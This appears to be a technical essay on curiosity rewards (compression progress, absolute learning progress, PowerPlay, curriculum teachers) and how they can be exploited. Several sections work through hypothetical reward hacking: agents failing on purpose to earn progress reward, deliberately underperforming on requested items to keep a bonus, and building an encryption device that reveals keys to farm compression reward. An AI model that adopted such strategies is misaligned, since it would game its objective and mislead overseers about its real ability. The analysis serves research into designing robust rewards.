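Schmidhuber's first principle is to store everything. He estimates that a human brain could record about 100,000 bits per second for a lifetime of 3 billion seconds, or 3 × 10¹⁴ bits (about 37 terabytes). Storage on that scale is affordable, but if the agent re-reads the whole record after every new observation, a record ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much work in total. In his later *On Learning to Think* (2015), he concedes that repeated tests on the entire history seem impractical and proposes penalising the controller for the time they take. The penalty favours discoveries that the agent can verify quickly over those that need a long test.

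Replay mixes old data into the training on new data. Marek and colleagues avoid storing old data by freezing a copy of the model before each new task and having the copy generate examples of what it already knows. This eliminated forgetting in their sequence of four small tasks. When they taught a model with a billion parameters to write code in a hardware description language, they also penalized changes to its predictions for the generated text, and forgetting was nearly eliminated. Most of their runs used a batch of replay for every batch of new data, which roughly doubles the data per step, but the model can then train at a higher learning rate and finish sooner.

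Generated replay has had mixed results elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues tried several methods that need no stored data, including generated replay, and only one, which froze part of the network, raised accuracy above 22 percent. Their model had to remember individual facts about 100,000 people, and random samples may miss many of those facts. A frozen copy of the model also can't reproduce anything the model forgot before the copy was made, so it doesn't protect against a controller that causes forgetting before then.

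### Accepting only harmless updates

In Schmidhuber's published loop, training returns a "hopefully better" compressor, and the loop keeps it even if it is worse. A designer could add an acceptance test that restores the old compressor whenever the new one needs more bits for the stored history. The loop already holds and measures both versions, so the test itself needs almost no extra computation or memory. Because the test reverses every overall loss in compression, no reward is negative, and clipped and signed rewards become identical.

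A test that compares only total bits accepts an update that saves 500 bits on new data and loses 300 on old data. Testing each part of the history separately would block that update, but a strict version would also block many useful ones, because small random losses are common in neural networks. Allowing a loss of 10 bits per round would let more of these updates through, but the losses could add up to 10,000 bits over 1,000 rounds unless the designer compares each version with the best one so far.

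In the network studied by Palit and colleagues, an acceptance test run during the collapse would have rejected training that later restored part of the old knowledge. No acceptance test stops the controller from postponing learning until more data arrive, which can also raise the reward.

### Frozen copies and frozen parts

A learner can prevent forgetting by saving copies of its model that training no longer changes. The agent built by Hwang and colleagues stores its old curiosity modules, and it forgot less and scored better in Atari games with varied scenery. The main drawback is the memory required. A model with 70 billion parameters takes 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a hundred copies take 14 terabytes. A compressor built from them must also record which copy encodes each stretch of data, which takes about 7 bits per switch. Anything one copy learns later also doesn't improve the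 others.

Freezing only part of a network needs far less memory. Zheng and colleagues kept the bottom layers fixed and raised accuracy on the old task from 11 to 44 percent, twice the result of the next best method. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed slowing down learning on the weights that matter most for old tasks instead of freezing them. Both methods make it harder for the network to learn anything that requires different values for the frozen or slowed weights.

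### PowerPlay's rule

*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) builds a ban on forgetting into its definition of progress. The system invents a new problem together with a change to its solver. It accepts the pair only if the old solver can't solve the new problem and the changed solver can solve it and every earlier problem. Because the solver must keep every skill, the system can't earn credit by forgetting one and relearning it.

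The obvious drawback is the amount of retesting. With 67 problems, checking every earlier problem at each step takes 2,211 tests, even if the first proposed change always succeeds. Schmidhuber reduces the number by recording which parts of the solver each problem uses and retesting only the problems that a change could affect. In *First Experiments with PowerPlay*, Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012) ran such a system for eight hours on an ordinary PC. It learned 67 new ways of moving a viewing window over a photograph, changing on average only 2.9 of its network's 1,120 weights for each. The system needed so little computation partly because its search favours problems that are quick to verify and nobody set it any tasks from outside.

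The rule also makes the solver less flexible. Schmidhuber expects new problems to become harder to find as the list of protected skills grows. If the environment changes, the solver must still reproduce its recorded solutions to the old version, even if they have become useless. He offers a softer variant that lets the solver forget a skill if its overall performance across all problems still improves by a minimum amount. Relearning the lost skill can then count as progress again, but only after a larger gain elsewhere has made up for the loss.

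## Absolute learning progress as a teaching signal

PowerPlay protects old skills by retesting them before it accepts a change. Another approach, which takes less computation, is to let the learner forget and then send it back to practise the skills it is losing. A separate program, the teacher, chooses the learner's next task. It scores each task by how much the learner's performance on it has recently risen or fallen, and picks high-scoring tasks more often.

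When a learner's success on a task falls, a signed progress score ranks that task below impossible ones, and a score clipped at zero ranks it level with them. Only an absolute score raises its priority. Under an absolute score, the learner still gets little practice on tasks it has mastered or cannot do, because its performance on them barely changes.

### Four versions of the formula

Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, built this idea into SAGG-RIAC, a system in which a robot sets its own goals, such as positions for its hand to reach. SAGG-RIAC divides the possible goals into regions and rates how close each attempt came to its goal. Each region then gets an interest value:

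interest = |sum of ratings in the older half of recent attempts − sum in the newer half| / number of recent attempts

The robot typically picks about 70 percent of its goals from regions chosen in proportion to their interest, and most of the rest at random. Baranes and Oudeyer give a practical reason for the absolute value. If part of the robot's body breaks, it may no longer reach places it used to reach easily, and it should go back to check whether it can learn to reach them again.

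Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, applied the idea to neural networks. For each task, their simplest teacher keeps a running average Q of the changes in score:

new Q = α × (latest score − previous score) + (1 − α) × old Q

The teacher then favours tasks with a large |Q|. In the main experiment, a network learned to add numbers of up to nine digits. Using |Q| instead of Q helped almost every version of the teacher, and the versions that used it beat the best hand-made curriculum. This is direct evidence for counting drops in performance as well as gains, although it comes from three runs per method. In a variant where the two numbers could differ in length, practising all tasks equally did surprisingly well, and the hand-made curriculum was hard to beat.

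Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2018), in *CURIOUS*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach, push, lift and stack. The arm spends one episode in ten testing itself. Its learning progress (LP) on a task is its success rate over the latest batch of tests minus its success rate over the batch before. With N tasks, the probability of practising task i is

p(i) = ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LP(i)| / (sum of |LP| over all tasks)

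where ε is the share of practice spread evenly over all tasks. If ε is 0.2 and four tasks have LP values of 0.3, −0.2, 0 and 0, they get 53, 37, 5 and 5 percent of the practice. The task that the arm is forgetting comes second.

Colas and colleagues tested recovery from a sudden loss by shifting the arm's perception of one cube. Agents that chose tasks at random took 78,000 episodes to regain 95 percent of their earlier performance, while CURIOUS took 43,000. The experiment did not include a clipped teacher, so it does not show how much of the faster recovery came from counting losses. A clipped teacher would also have favoured the damaged task once the arm began to recover.

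Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, taught simulated walkers to cross obstacle tracks. Because a walker never sees exactly the same track twice, their method, ALP-GMM, compares each result with the one on the most similar earlier track:

ALP = |new reward − reward on the most similar earlier track|

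ALP-GMM groups recent tracks into clusters and draws new ones mostly from clusters with a high average absolute learning progress (ALP). Walkers with short legs, for which most tracks were impossible, mastered 14.9 percent of the test tracks when trained with ALP-GMM. They mastered 8.6 percent with an adapted version of RIAC, the predecessor of SAGG-RIAC, fewer with random tracks, and more than 20 percent with a hand-made curriculum. RIAC also used absolute progress, so these results compare ways of grouping tasks and don't show whether absolute or clipped scores work better.

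### Losing and rediscovering items in Minecraft

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) compared the two scores directly. The agent played Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. In each task, it had five minutes to obtain one of 107 items. Some items, such as dirt, lie on the surface, while others, such as diamonds, require a series of tools and a deep mine. The agent received one point for each requested item it obtained, and most versions of the experiment added an exploration bonus for collecting items, requested or not.

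The teacher keeps two running averages of the success rate for each item. The fast average follows recent results. The slow average is a running average of the fast one, so it lags behind. The absolute score is the gap between them:

LP = |f(fast) − f(slow)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.8p)

The clipped score equals the same gap when the fast average is higher and zero otherwise. The function f stretches differences between low success rates, because the team wanted the agent to learn many items rather than perfect a few. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 counts about eight times as much as a rise from 0.6 to 0.7. The teacher then gives most of the practice to the 10 to 20 percent of items with the highest scores.

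An item counted as learned once the agent obtained it on more than 5 percent of requests.

| How the teacher chose items | Exploration bonus | Items learned |
|---|---|---|
| All equally | None | 17 |
| All equally | For every item | 43 |
| All equally | Only for items not yet learned reliably | about 70 |
| Clipped learning progress | Only for items not yet learned reliably | 79 |
| Absolute learning progress | Only for items not yet learned reliably | 82 |

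Kanitscheider and colleagues show only one run of each version, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors and results varied little between runs. They give no figures for that variation, so a lead of three items is weak evidence that the absolute score is better.

The difference in stability was much larger. The clipped teacher went through cycles in which the agent lost a large share of its items and later rediscovered them. Kanitscheider and colleagues trace the losses to a feedback loop:

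1. The agent gets slightly better at collecting a surface item, such as a sapling.
2. The clipped teacher asks for saplings more often, so the agent spends more time on the surface.
3. Being on the surface makes the agent better at collecting other surface items too, and the teacher asks for those as well.
4. The agent spends less time underground and forgets how to obtain underground items on request.
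5. The success rate for those items falls, but the clipped score treats the fall as zero, so the teacher doesn't ask for them more often.

Only 24 of the 107 items are on the surface, so the number of items the agent could obtain dropped sharply. After 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, success underground began to rise again, the teacher shifted practice there, and the agent quickly recovered the lost items. The speed of the recovery suggests that the network had kept much of the skill. A teacher that uses absolute learning progress interrupts the loop at the last step, because it assigns more practice underground as soon as success there falls. Occasional practice of old items was enough to prevent the cycles.

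The learner was rewarded for items and the clipped teacher followed a fixed rule, so no part of the system was rewarded for forgetting. The cycles show that a clipped score can produce repeated forgetting and relearning even when nothing is trying to exploit it.

### Later teachers

The fast and slow averages need results for every item, which becomes expensive when there are many tasks. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained an agent on 25,000 goals written in ordinary language, 80 percent of them impossible. Testing each goal only once would take 25,000 episodes, and 20 such rounds would take as many episodes as the entire training run. MAGELLAN instead trains a language model to predict the agent's success rate C on any goal from its description:

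ALP = |current C − earlier C|

The earlier value of C comes from a stored copy of the same predictor. Results on one goal also change the predictions for similar goals, so the teacher can estimate progress on goals the agent hasn't practised. MAGELLAN was the only method to reach 90 percent success in every category without relying on experts to group the goals. But its progress score measures a change in the predictor, so when the predictor corrects an earlier mistake, the goal appears to show progress even if the agent has learned nothing.

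An absolute score can only detect forgetting on tasks that the teacher still tests. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a training run that retired tasks once the agent had mastered them. Between steps 350 and 500, the average reward on the retired tasks fell from about 0.95 to 0.85. The training statistics covered only current tasks, so they did not show the drop. Part of the drop came from badly formatted or overlong answers, which rose from 3 to 28 in 1,200 attempts on one set of tasks. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) addresses the same kind of forgetting in language models trained on a fixed pool of problems. Many training methods skip problems that the model always solves, because these contribute nothing to the next update. The paper's method, ReMind, brings them back later.

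A drop in performance can also overstate how much the agent has forgotten, as the quick recovery in Minecraft suggests. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) proposes, as future work, letting the agent adapt to a task before each measurement and then taking the absolute change in its adapted performance. A skill that returned after a few attempts would then hardly count as lost.

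It is unclear how well these teachers transfer to new problems. *Syllabus* (Sullivan, Pégoud et al., 2024) tested four curriculum methods, including the one from the Minecraft experiment, in four environments and found that popular methods were far less effective outside the environments where their developers first tested them.

### Who receives the reward

Absolute progress is useful to a teacher as a forecast of what the learner could gain. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel, 2026) defines the value of a curriculum as the learner's final weighted performance on all tasks. This is equivalent to adding up signed progress, so a loss on any task lowers the total. The paper interprets a teacher's score for a task as an estimate of how much the learner would gain from practising it next. A recent loss of 0.3 on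 a task has no value in itself, but the learner may be able to gain 0.3 by going back to that task.

Matiisen and colleagues keep the same distinction. They define the teacher's reward as the signed change in score, so the rewards for rises and falls cancel in the total. They use the absolute value only to choose the next task. The learner's reward doesn't include the teacher's score in any of these systems. In CURIOUS, for example, the arm's controller gets 0 when it meets its goal and −1 when it doesn't, whatever its learning progress.

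The danger arises when a teacher learns to maximise absolute progress over a whole course of training. Suppose a learner starts with a success rate of zero on two tasks, A and B. Practising both together raises each success rate by 0.3 per session, up to a limit of 0.9. Practising one task alone raises its success rate to 0.9 in one session, but lowers the other task's rate to 0.3 if it was higher. The teacher tests the learner on both tasks after each of ten sessions.

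| Schedule | Final success on A and B | Signed total | Clipped total | Absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise both together | 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Alternate between A and B | 0.3 and 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 12.0 |

Practising both tasks together yields 0.6 in each of the first three sessions and nothing afterwards. Alternating yields 0.9 in the first session, 1.5 in the second, and 1.2 in every later session for the rest of training. A teacher rewarded for absolute progress would therefore choose alternation, even though the student never masters both tasks that way. Even if each session counts 10 percent less than the one before, alternating yields a total of about 7.8 and joint practice about 1.6.

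Most of the teachers described above use bandit algorithms, which estimate how much reward each task has produced recently and favour the tasks that produced the most. They don't plan ahead, so they can't choose practice on B in order to make A rewarding again. They may still end up alternating when two tasks interfere strongly, since each session on one task raises the reward for the other. A teacher trained by reinforcement learning over many complete curricula could learn to plan such a cycle, so it needs a signed reward, in which forgetting counts as negative. Pappalardo and colleagues cite earlier work that trained teachers this way and note that it takes a great deal of computation, because every trial curriculum requires training a learner.

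The signed reward also depends on when the learner is tested. The version Matiisen and colleagues designed for reinforcement learning scores only the task the learner has just practised. If each test in the example came at the end of a session, every score after the first two sessions would be 0.9. Alternating would then earn a total of 1.8 under all three rules, the same as joint practice, even though the learner finishes with a success rate of 0.3 on one task. Testing every task after each session avoids this but takes more computation.

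The incentive is worse when the agent that performs the tasks also receives the absolute progress as reward, because it can fail on purpose without forgetting anything. Under the CURIOUS measure, an agent can alternate indefinitely between failing every test in one batch and passing every test in the next, and each switch changes its success rate by 1, the maximum. Under a signed reward, the rises and drops in success rate would cancel out.

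Even a learner rewarded only for completing tasks can benefit from influencing which tasks the teacher chooses. If it succeeds every time at reaching and one time in ten at stacking, it gets more reward when the teacher asks it to reach. Once its success at reaching stops changing, a teacher that follows absolute learning progress moves on to stacking. The learner could delay this by letting its success at reaching swing between 0.5 and 1. It would then average 0.75 on reaching tasks, compared with 0.1 on stacking. The learner has a reason to do this only if its training credits it with effects on later tasks, rather than rewarding each episode separately.

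### A bonus that comes back after failure

The exploration bonus in the Minecraft experiment creates a similar incentive. An item qualifies for the bonus while the agent's success rate on requests for it is below 0.1, so an item that has stopped qualifying will qualify again if the rate falls back below that level. Under the published formula, the first copy of a qualifying item that the agent collects in an episode earns 0.25 points, and further copies earn less. The agent earns the bonus even when the current task is to get a different item.

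An agent could therefore collect an item in every episode but avoid it whenever the teacher asked for it. Suppose an episode contains ten tasks spread evenly over the 107 items. The teacher then requests any given item about once in eleven episodes, so an agent that always collects it on request earns about 0.09 points per episode from it. An agent that avoids it on request, and so keeps its success rate below 0.1, earns 0.25 points per episode. Collecting on request earns more only if the teacher requests the item more often than about once in four episodes. A teacher guided by learning progress may not ask that often, because an item with a steady, low success rate shows no progress. However, the agent risks ending the episode early by avoiding requested items, because two failed tasks in a row end it.

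Kanitscheider and colleagues report no such behaviour, and their training method makes it unlikely. The success rate is a running average over many episodes, so one refusal hardly affects it, and any bonus preserved by refusing would arrive in later episodes. A full episode lasts 9,000 steps, and their discount factor of 0.999 reduces a reward 5,000 steps away to less than 1 percent of its value. An agent trained to maximise its reward over its whole lifetime would have more reason to stay bad at the task.

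The returning bonus helps the agent recover an item that it has really forgotten. With an absolute teacher, the extra practice already does part of this, so the designer could permanently remove an item from the bonus once the agent had learned it and rely on the teacher instead. Kanitscheider and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Progress that is only noise

An absolute score can also be high when performance hasn't changed. Suppose the learner's true success rate on a task stays at 0.5, and the teacher estimates it from 50 trials, then later from another 50. Each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so their difference has a standard deviation of 0.1. The signed difference averages zero because rises and falls are equally likely, but its absolute value averages about 0.08. A clipped score, which counts falls as zero, averages about 0.04.

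For a true success rate p and n trials per estimate, the average absolute difference is approximately

2 × √(p(1 − p) / (πn))

Sampling noise in the measured success rate is largest when the true rate p is 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1. Noise therefore draws a teacher towards tasks at which the learner sometimes succeeds but is no longer improving. Kanitscheider and colleagues give the example of collecting jungle wood when only 20 percent of episodes start in a jungle, so the success rate can't rise above 0.2 however skilled the agent becomes. They prefer learning progress to success-rate thresholds partly because it should ignore such tasks. With 50 trials per estimate, though, noise alone would give the jungle task an average absolute change of about 0.064, more than that of a new task whose success rate had really risen from 0 to 0.05. Their function f corrects this by magnifying differences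 most at the lowest success rates. The new task's rise becomes about 0.32, while the noise on the jungle task becomes only about 0.085.

If an agent received the absolute score as its reward, the noisy-TV problem would return. A task with a fixed success rate of 0.5 would yield about 80 points over 1,000 comparisons, while steadily improving from a success rate of 0 to 1 would yield only 1 point.

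Halving the noise takes four times as many trials, so lowering the average from 0.08 to 0.01 would take about 3,200 trials per estimate.

Smoothing can reduce the false signal without more trials per estimate, provided that the teacher averages the signed changes before taking the absolute value. Matiisen and colleagues do this with a moving average, Q. With α = 0.1, the false signal from 50-trial estimates falls from 0.08 to about 0.006. A sudden loss of 0.3 first moves Q by only 0.03, but that is still five times the noise. ALP-GMM takes the absolute value of each single-episode comparison and averages afterwards, so the errors cannot cancel. A track on which a walker scores 0 half the time and 230 the other half would show an average ALP of 115 without any learning.

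Too much smoothing makes the teacher slow to respond. Colas and colleagues found that their moving averages kept the arm practising tasks it had already mastered and delayed its move to newly learnable ones. Kanitscheider and colleagues work out the trade-off for two estimates taken a time Δt apart:

expected squared error ≈ 2σ² / (nΔt²) + c²Δt² / 4

σ² is the variance of a single trial and c is the curvature of the learning curve, meaning how quickly its slope changes. A short gap makes the first term large, because the noise is large relative to the small change between the two estimates. A long gap makes the second term large, because the slope may have changed in the meantime. The best gap shrinks with the fourth root of the number of trials, so halving it takes 16 times as many trials.

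A threshold can remove most of the remaining noise. With 50 trials per estimate and a success rate of 0.5, ignoring changes smaller than 0.2 would filter out about 95 percent of the false signals. But it would also hide slow forgetting. If a learner's success rate fell by 0.05 between tests, each change would be below the threshold, even after the rate had dropped from 0.9 to 0.5. To catch such a decline, the teacher has to compare new results with both the previous test and an older reference, such as the learner's best reliable score.

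## Encrypted streams and hidden seeds

An agent can also collect compression progress without its compressor ever getting worse. It needs a stream of data that looks random and a short key that later makes the whole stream predictable. When the key arrives, the stream's code length drops sharply, and the agent gets a reward almost as large as the stream. It can repeat this with a new stream and a new key. A signed reward doesn't prevent this, because it penalizes the agent only when compression gets worse.

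### Two versions of the objection

Schmidhuber presented his theory at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. During questions, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches the risks of advanced AI, raised an objection that he has since recounted more than once.

In the talk transcribed in MIRI's *AI Alignment* (2016), Yudkowsky says that Schmidhuber proposed better compression of environmental data as the only goal an AI needs. Yudkowsky answered that an agent would best achieve this goal by building a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. His *Unforeseen maximum* adds that the device would generate random keys internally and encrypt highly regular data. An observer would see only noise until the key revealed, for example, a long row of ones.

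In 2009 Steve Rayhawk made a similar point privately to Moshe Looks, a researcher at Google, who published it a year later in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*. Rayhawk's version uses a pseudorandom generator, a short program that expands a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random to anyone without the seed. The agent records the sequence and then looks up the seed. Rayhawk was criticising the theory as an account of human interests. Under the theory, each seed is a great discovery, yet most people would find looking up seeds very dull.

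An encrypted stream and a stream generated from a hidden seed are mathematically almost the same. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jax, a software library for numerical computing, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. A device that encrypts a regular stream is therefore a pseudorandom generator, and its key is the seed.

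### What one key is worth

Suppose a device expands a 128-bit seed into 1,000,000 bits. Shen (2009), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability*, explains why an observer can't compress the result. The observer can't feasibly work out the seed from the sequence, and any quick test for patterns gives almost the same results as it would on truly random bits. A file compressor such as gzip would rarely shorten it. Once the observer sees the seed, the sequence is obviously simple. This explanation assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on them, but nobody has proved that they exist.

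The old compressor doesn't use the key to regenerate the stream, so it stores both in full, which takes 1,000,128 bits. The new compressor stores the key and regenerates the stream from it. If the instructions for doing so take 2,000 bits, the total is 2,128 bits, and the agent earns 998,000. The reward for the next stream is slightly larger, because the compressor already contains the generator. It needs only the new key and perhaps 50 bits to specify where the key applies, so the agent earns 999,950. With a hundred keys, the agent earns about 100 million bits, compared with 3,000 for the discovery about the flickering lamp.

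Each stream takes ten seconds to watch at 100,000 bits per second, Schmidhuber's estimate for human senses. The agent earns about one bit of reward for every bit it observes, which is close to the maximum. Total reward is the data's code length on arrival minus its final code length, and a compressor that never does worse than storing raw data uses at most one bit to encode each arriving bit. Ordinary discoveries yield less reward per bit because real data are usually partly predictable from the start and partly noise even after learning.

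The safeguards against forgetting hardly help. A stored copy of the best earlier compressor doesn't contain the new key, so it also needs the full million bits for the new stream. Dividing each reward by the length of the history reduces the gain to about 0.01 bits per symbol by the hundredth stream, unless the agent keeps lengthening its streams in proportion to its history.

The protection against the noisy TV fails too. Mittal and Gupta's limit on total reward, the starting code length minus the entropy, is zero for a million fair coin flips. But a million-bit stream generated from a 128-bit seed has an entropy of at most 128 bits, so its limit is at least 999,872 bits. Each new seed adds another stream with its own limit.

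The reward also depends on the order of the data. If the device revealed the key before the stream, a compressor that knew the generator could predict every bit, and the agent would earn nothing, even though it would end up with the same data and the same compressor. Finzi and colleagues prove that, unlike in classical information theory, the total information in two pieces of data can depend on which comes first for an observer with limited computing time, assuming that a suitable one-way function exists.

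### How the gain depends on computing power

Looks considers a seed of n bits that expands into 2ⁿ bits, and asks what the agent gains by learning the seed. The gain depends on how the agent measures code length and which compression programs it can find.

Suppose first that the agent can use any program, however slow, without penalty. Even without the seed, it can write a program that tries every possible seed until one reproduces the beginning of the stream, then uses that seed to generate the rest. With a 128-bit seed, the program has to contain roughly the first 128 bits of the stream. These take up as much space as the seed would, so learning the seed saves almost no space.

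The result changes slightly under Schmidhuber's alternative measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time. Trying every seed takes about n × 2ⁿ steps, whose logarithm is n + log n. A program that contains the seed must still write 2ⁿ bits, which takes at least 2ⁿ steps and adds n. The agent gains the difference, log n, which is 7 bits for a 128-bit seed.

That figure assumes a stream of 2¹²⁸ bits, far more than any agent could observe. For a stream of a million bits, the search takes about 2¹³⁵ steps and writing out the stream takes only about 2²⁰, so the gain is about 135 − 20 = 115 bits, which is still tiny compared with the length of the stream.

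Neither calculation applies to an agent that cannot carry out the search. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent performing 10 trillion operations per second would need about 10²⁰ years for 2¹³⁵ steps. Its old compressor stores the million bits, so revealing the key earns it nearly the full reward. Penalizing running time makes no difference, because copying out a million stored bits is fast.

| Agent's situation | Gain from a 128-bit key to a 1,000,000-bit stream |
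|---|---|
| Can try every seed, running time free | almost 0 |
| Can try every seed, running time charged logarithmically | about 115 bits |
| Cannot try every seed | almost 1,000,000 bits |

Looks points out that Schmidhuber's principle is intended for agents with limited computing power. An agent with unlimited power would find the shortest description of its data as soon as they arrived, leaving nothing to discover later. A real agent can make compression progress on old data only because it misses patterns at first, and this is why it is rewarded both for scientific discoveries and for finding the hidden seed.

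Even if a designer rewarded only patterns that the agent works out for itself, the agent could have the device reveal all but 40 bits of each key. At 10 trillion operations per second, it could find the missing bits in about four seconds. It would have done real work to compress the stream but learned nothing useful.

### What an agent that built the device already knows

An agent that built the device and chose the key itself knows enough to compress the output from the start. The agent's history, as Schmidhuber defines it, includes its actions, so it already contains the key, and a good compressor could use the key to predict the stream. But the reward depends on what the agent's compressor actually does, and a neural network that predicts the next bit may not have learned to carry out the encryption, even with the key in its training data.

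In Yudkowsky's version the device generates the key, so the agent knows everything about the device except those 128 bits. Because it knows the design, the agent doesn't have to encode the 2,000 bits of instructions, but it still needs a million bits to encode the stream until the key appears. It can't do the computation needed to work out the key itself.

Schmidhuber's formula offers a partial defence because it compares the old and new compressors on the same history, including the newest observation, which here is the key. After a few rounds, the old compressor may have learned the general rule that a newly revealed key decodes the stream before it. If it can read the whole history before encoding it, it will find the key and use it to shorten the stream. The new compressor does no better, so the reward is zero, even though the key has shortened the code by almost a million bits.

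This works only for compressors that can look ahead. A model that predicts each bit from earlier ones can't use a key that comes after the stream. It has to store the key in its weights through further training, which counts as progress under the formula. The agent could also exploit a compressor that looks ahead by having the device output each key in a new format, such as backwards or spelled out in words. Each format that the compressor doesn't recognise at first could earn another million bits.

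### Weighting data by importance

Looks proposes weighted compression progress, which scales each saving by the importance of the data. An agent would earn nothing for compressing pseudorandom sequences, unlike images of human faces or the knowledge in books. Looks concedes that this is less elegant than the original principle but thinks it may be more practical.

Weighting compression progress by importance reintroduces human values, because somebody has to decide what is important. Schmidhuber wanted to explain people's interest in faces, music and mathematics through compression progress alone. Once weights are added, they account for part of that interest. Looks accepts this for humans, and argues that even music and mathematics are worth compressing only because they are grounded in bodily experience.

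Weighting also depends on recognising worthless data. An agent that earns nothing for random bits but is rewarded for faces could use a seed to generate a million bits of detail in pictures of imaginary people. It has to store every freckle and stray hair until it sees the seed, after which it can regenerate them all. The weights would have to distinguish these faces from real ones, and the designer would have to anticipate similar tricks with every other valued kind of data. Measuring progress on a hidden test set avoids the need to judge the agent's own data, since a key to a private stream doesn't improve predictions on the test set.

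### Paying for information about the source

A designer could instead reward information gain, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the source of the data. If all 2¹²⁸ seeds are equally likely beforehand, learning the right one earns log₂ 2¹²⁸ = 128 bits, however long the stream is. With million-bit streams, the agent would earn about 13 bits per second instead of 100,000. Schmidhuber describes a curiosity reward of this kind from 1995, which compares a predictor's probabilities before and after new observations.

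The safeguard limits the gain to 128 bits only if the designer measures beliefs about the seed. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, note that researchers have measured information gain over fixed hypotheses, over hidden variables and over predictions of existing data. Suppose the designer measures predictions of the stream itself. The old model spreads its probability evenly over 2^1,000,000 possible streams and the new one puts it all on the correct stream, so the gain is a million bits again.

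Even then, the agent can adapt by shortening the streams. If the device emits 128 bits and then reveals their 128-bit key, half of the bits the agent observes count as information gained. An agent that observes 100,000 bits per second earns 50,000 bits of reward per second, half as much as under compression progress. To prevent this, the designer would have to reward only information about lasting features of the world and exclude keys that the device uses only once.

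A reward for information gain also misses many useful discoveries. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. The rules are short, and an ideal reasoner who knows them has nothing left to learn about the source of the games. A reward for information about that source would therefore give almost nothing for mastering chess, or for proving a theorem from known axioms. As with the seed, a small amount of information has consequences that take a great deal of computing to find, so a reward that excludes the seed because it contains little information also excludes mathematics.

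Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which is the length of the best model that an observer can build within a time limit. The randomness that the model leaves unexplained doesn't count. They prove that pseudorandom data have almost no epiplexity, however long the sequence. They intend the measure for choosing training data, but a reward based on it would in principle give an agent little for the device's output and still reward it for learning the strategies of chess.

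Measuring it is harder. Finzi and colleagues' simplest estimate adds up a model's loss on each example when it first arrives, then subtracts the final model's total loss on the same examples. If the final model has stored the key, the estimate is about a million bits for the stream, the same as the compression-progress reward. They call this estimate a heuristic and offer a more rigorous one that typically takes 2 to 10 times as long to compute.

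### What Schmidhuber's theory can answer

Schmidhuber probably knew of the objection by 2010, since Looks thanks him for helpful discussion. His written theory makes a more modest claim than the one Yudkowsky recounts. In the 2008 paper, he writes that the real goal of many cognitive systems is to solve problems set from outside, and he treats curiosity as an aid. On that view, the encrypted stream does harm only if it distracts the agent from those problems.

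If the two rewards are simply added, the agent would choose watching keys over its task. Suppose an hour's work on the task earns 10,000 points. An hour of watching keys earns 360 million bits, so the designer would have to multiply the curiosity reward by less than 1/36,000 for the task to earn more. The 3,000-bit discovery about the lamp would then earn less than 0.1 points, which leaves the agent little incentive for ordinary exploration.

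Schmidhuber also describes an agent that pursues curiosity mainly when it gets no external reward or doesn't know how to increase it. Giving external reward strict priority would stop the agent from abandoning a task it can already do. But it would not protect an agent that hasn't yet found any external reward, which is the agent that needs curiosity most.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber return to the question of what makes data interesting, and ask how an agent can predict compression progress before working on it. The main text of their paper doesn't discuss hidden seeds, but their most interesting case is a new object that allows a shorter description of what the agent has already stored, which is what a key does. They also find that the chance of further progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough, so the agent should favour whatever has produced progress most recently.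 A device that reveals a key every ten seconds would always rank near the top by this rule.

They consider the objection that an agent should look at the content of data and not only at its record of progress. They answer that an experienced agent would form expectations about different kinds of data, for example that noisy strings soon stop yielding progress. These expectations would help it avoid real noise, but they concern how much progress the data will bring, and an agent with experience of the device would correctly expect a lot from it.

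### Unforeseen maxima

Yudkowsky uses the example to illustrate a general problem, which he calls an unforeseen maximum. A designer gives an AI a goal U and has a separate idea of what is good, V. Among the plans the designer thinks of, the one that scores highest on U is π₁, which is also good by V. But the AI can choose from a larger set of plans, including some π₀ for which

E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁] and E[V | π₀] ≪ E[V | π₁]

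Here E[U | π] is plan π's expected score on U, and ≪ means "much less than". In the example, U is compression progress, π₁ is doing science and making art, and π₀ is building the encryption device. Yudkowsky suggests that people miss plans like π₀ because they search for ways of achieving U that they would also like. He adds that if the designer penalises π₀, the next-best plan will often be a close variant that is no better.

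The example shows that a simple, well-motivated formula can have a bad maximum that its inventor apparently overlooked after years of work on it. The possible safeguards give some support to the claim about close variants, because an agent can get around information gain by using shorter streams, around weighting by using imaginary faces, and around a compressor that looks for keys by using new key formats. However, these arguments are theoretical, and the hidden test set rules out the whole family of exploits.

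The example is less informative about goals in general. Yudkowsky's argument about those relies on the complexity of human values. He compares looking for a simple formula that captures them to looking for a 1,000-byte program that approximately reproduces *Hamlet*. This is a reason to doubt that any short formula could serve as an AI's only goal. It is a weaker argument against using one for a limited purpose, such as exploration, and Yudkowsky suggests that limited tasks and less forceful optimisation might reduce the problem.

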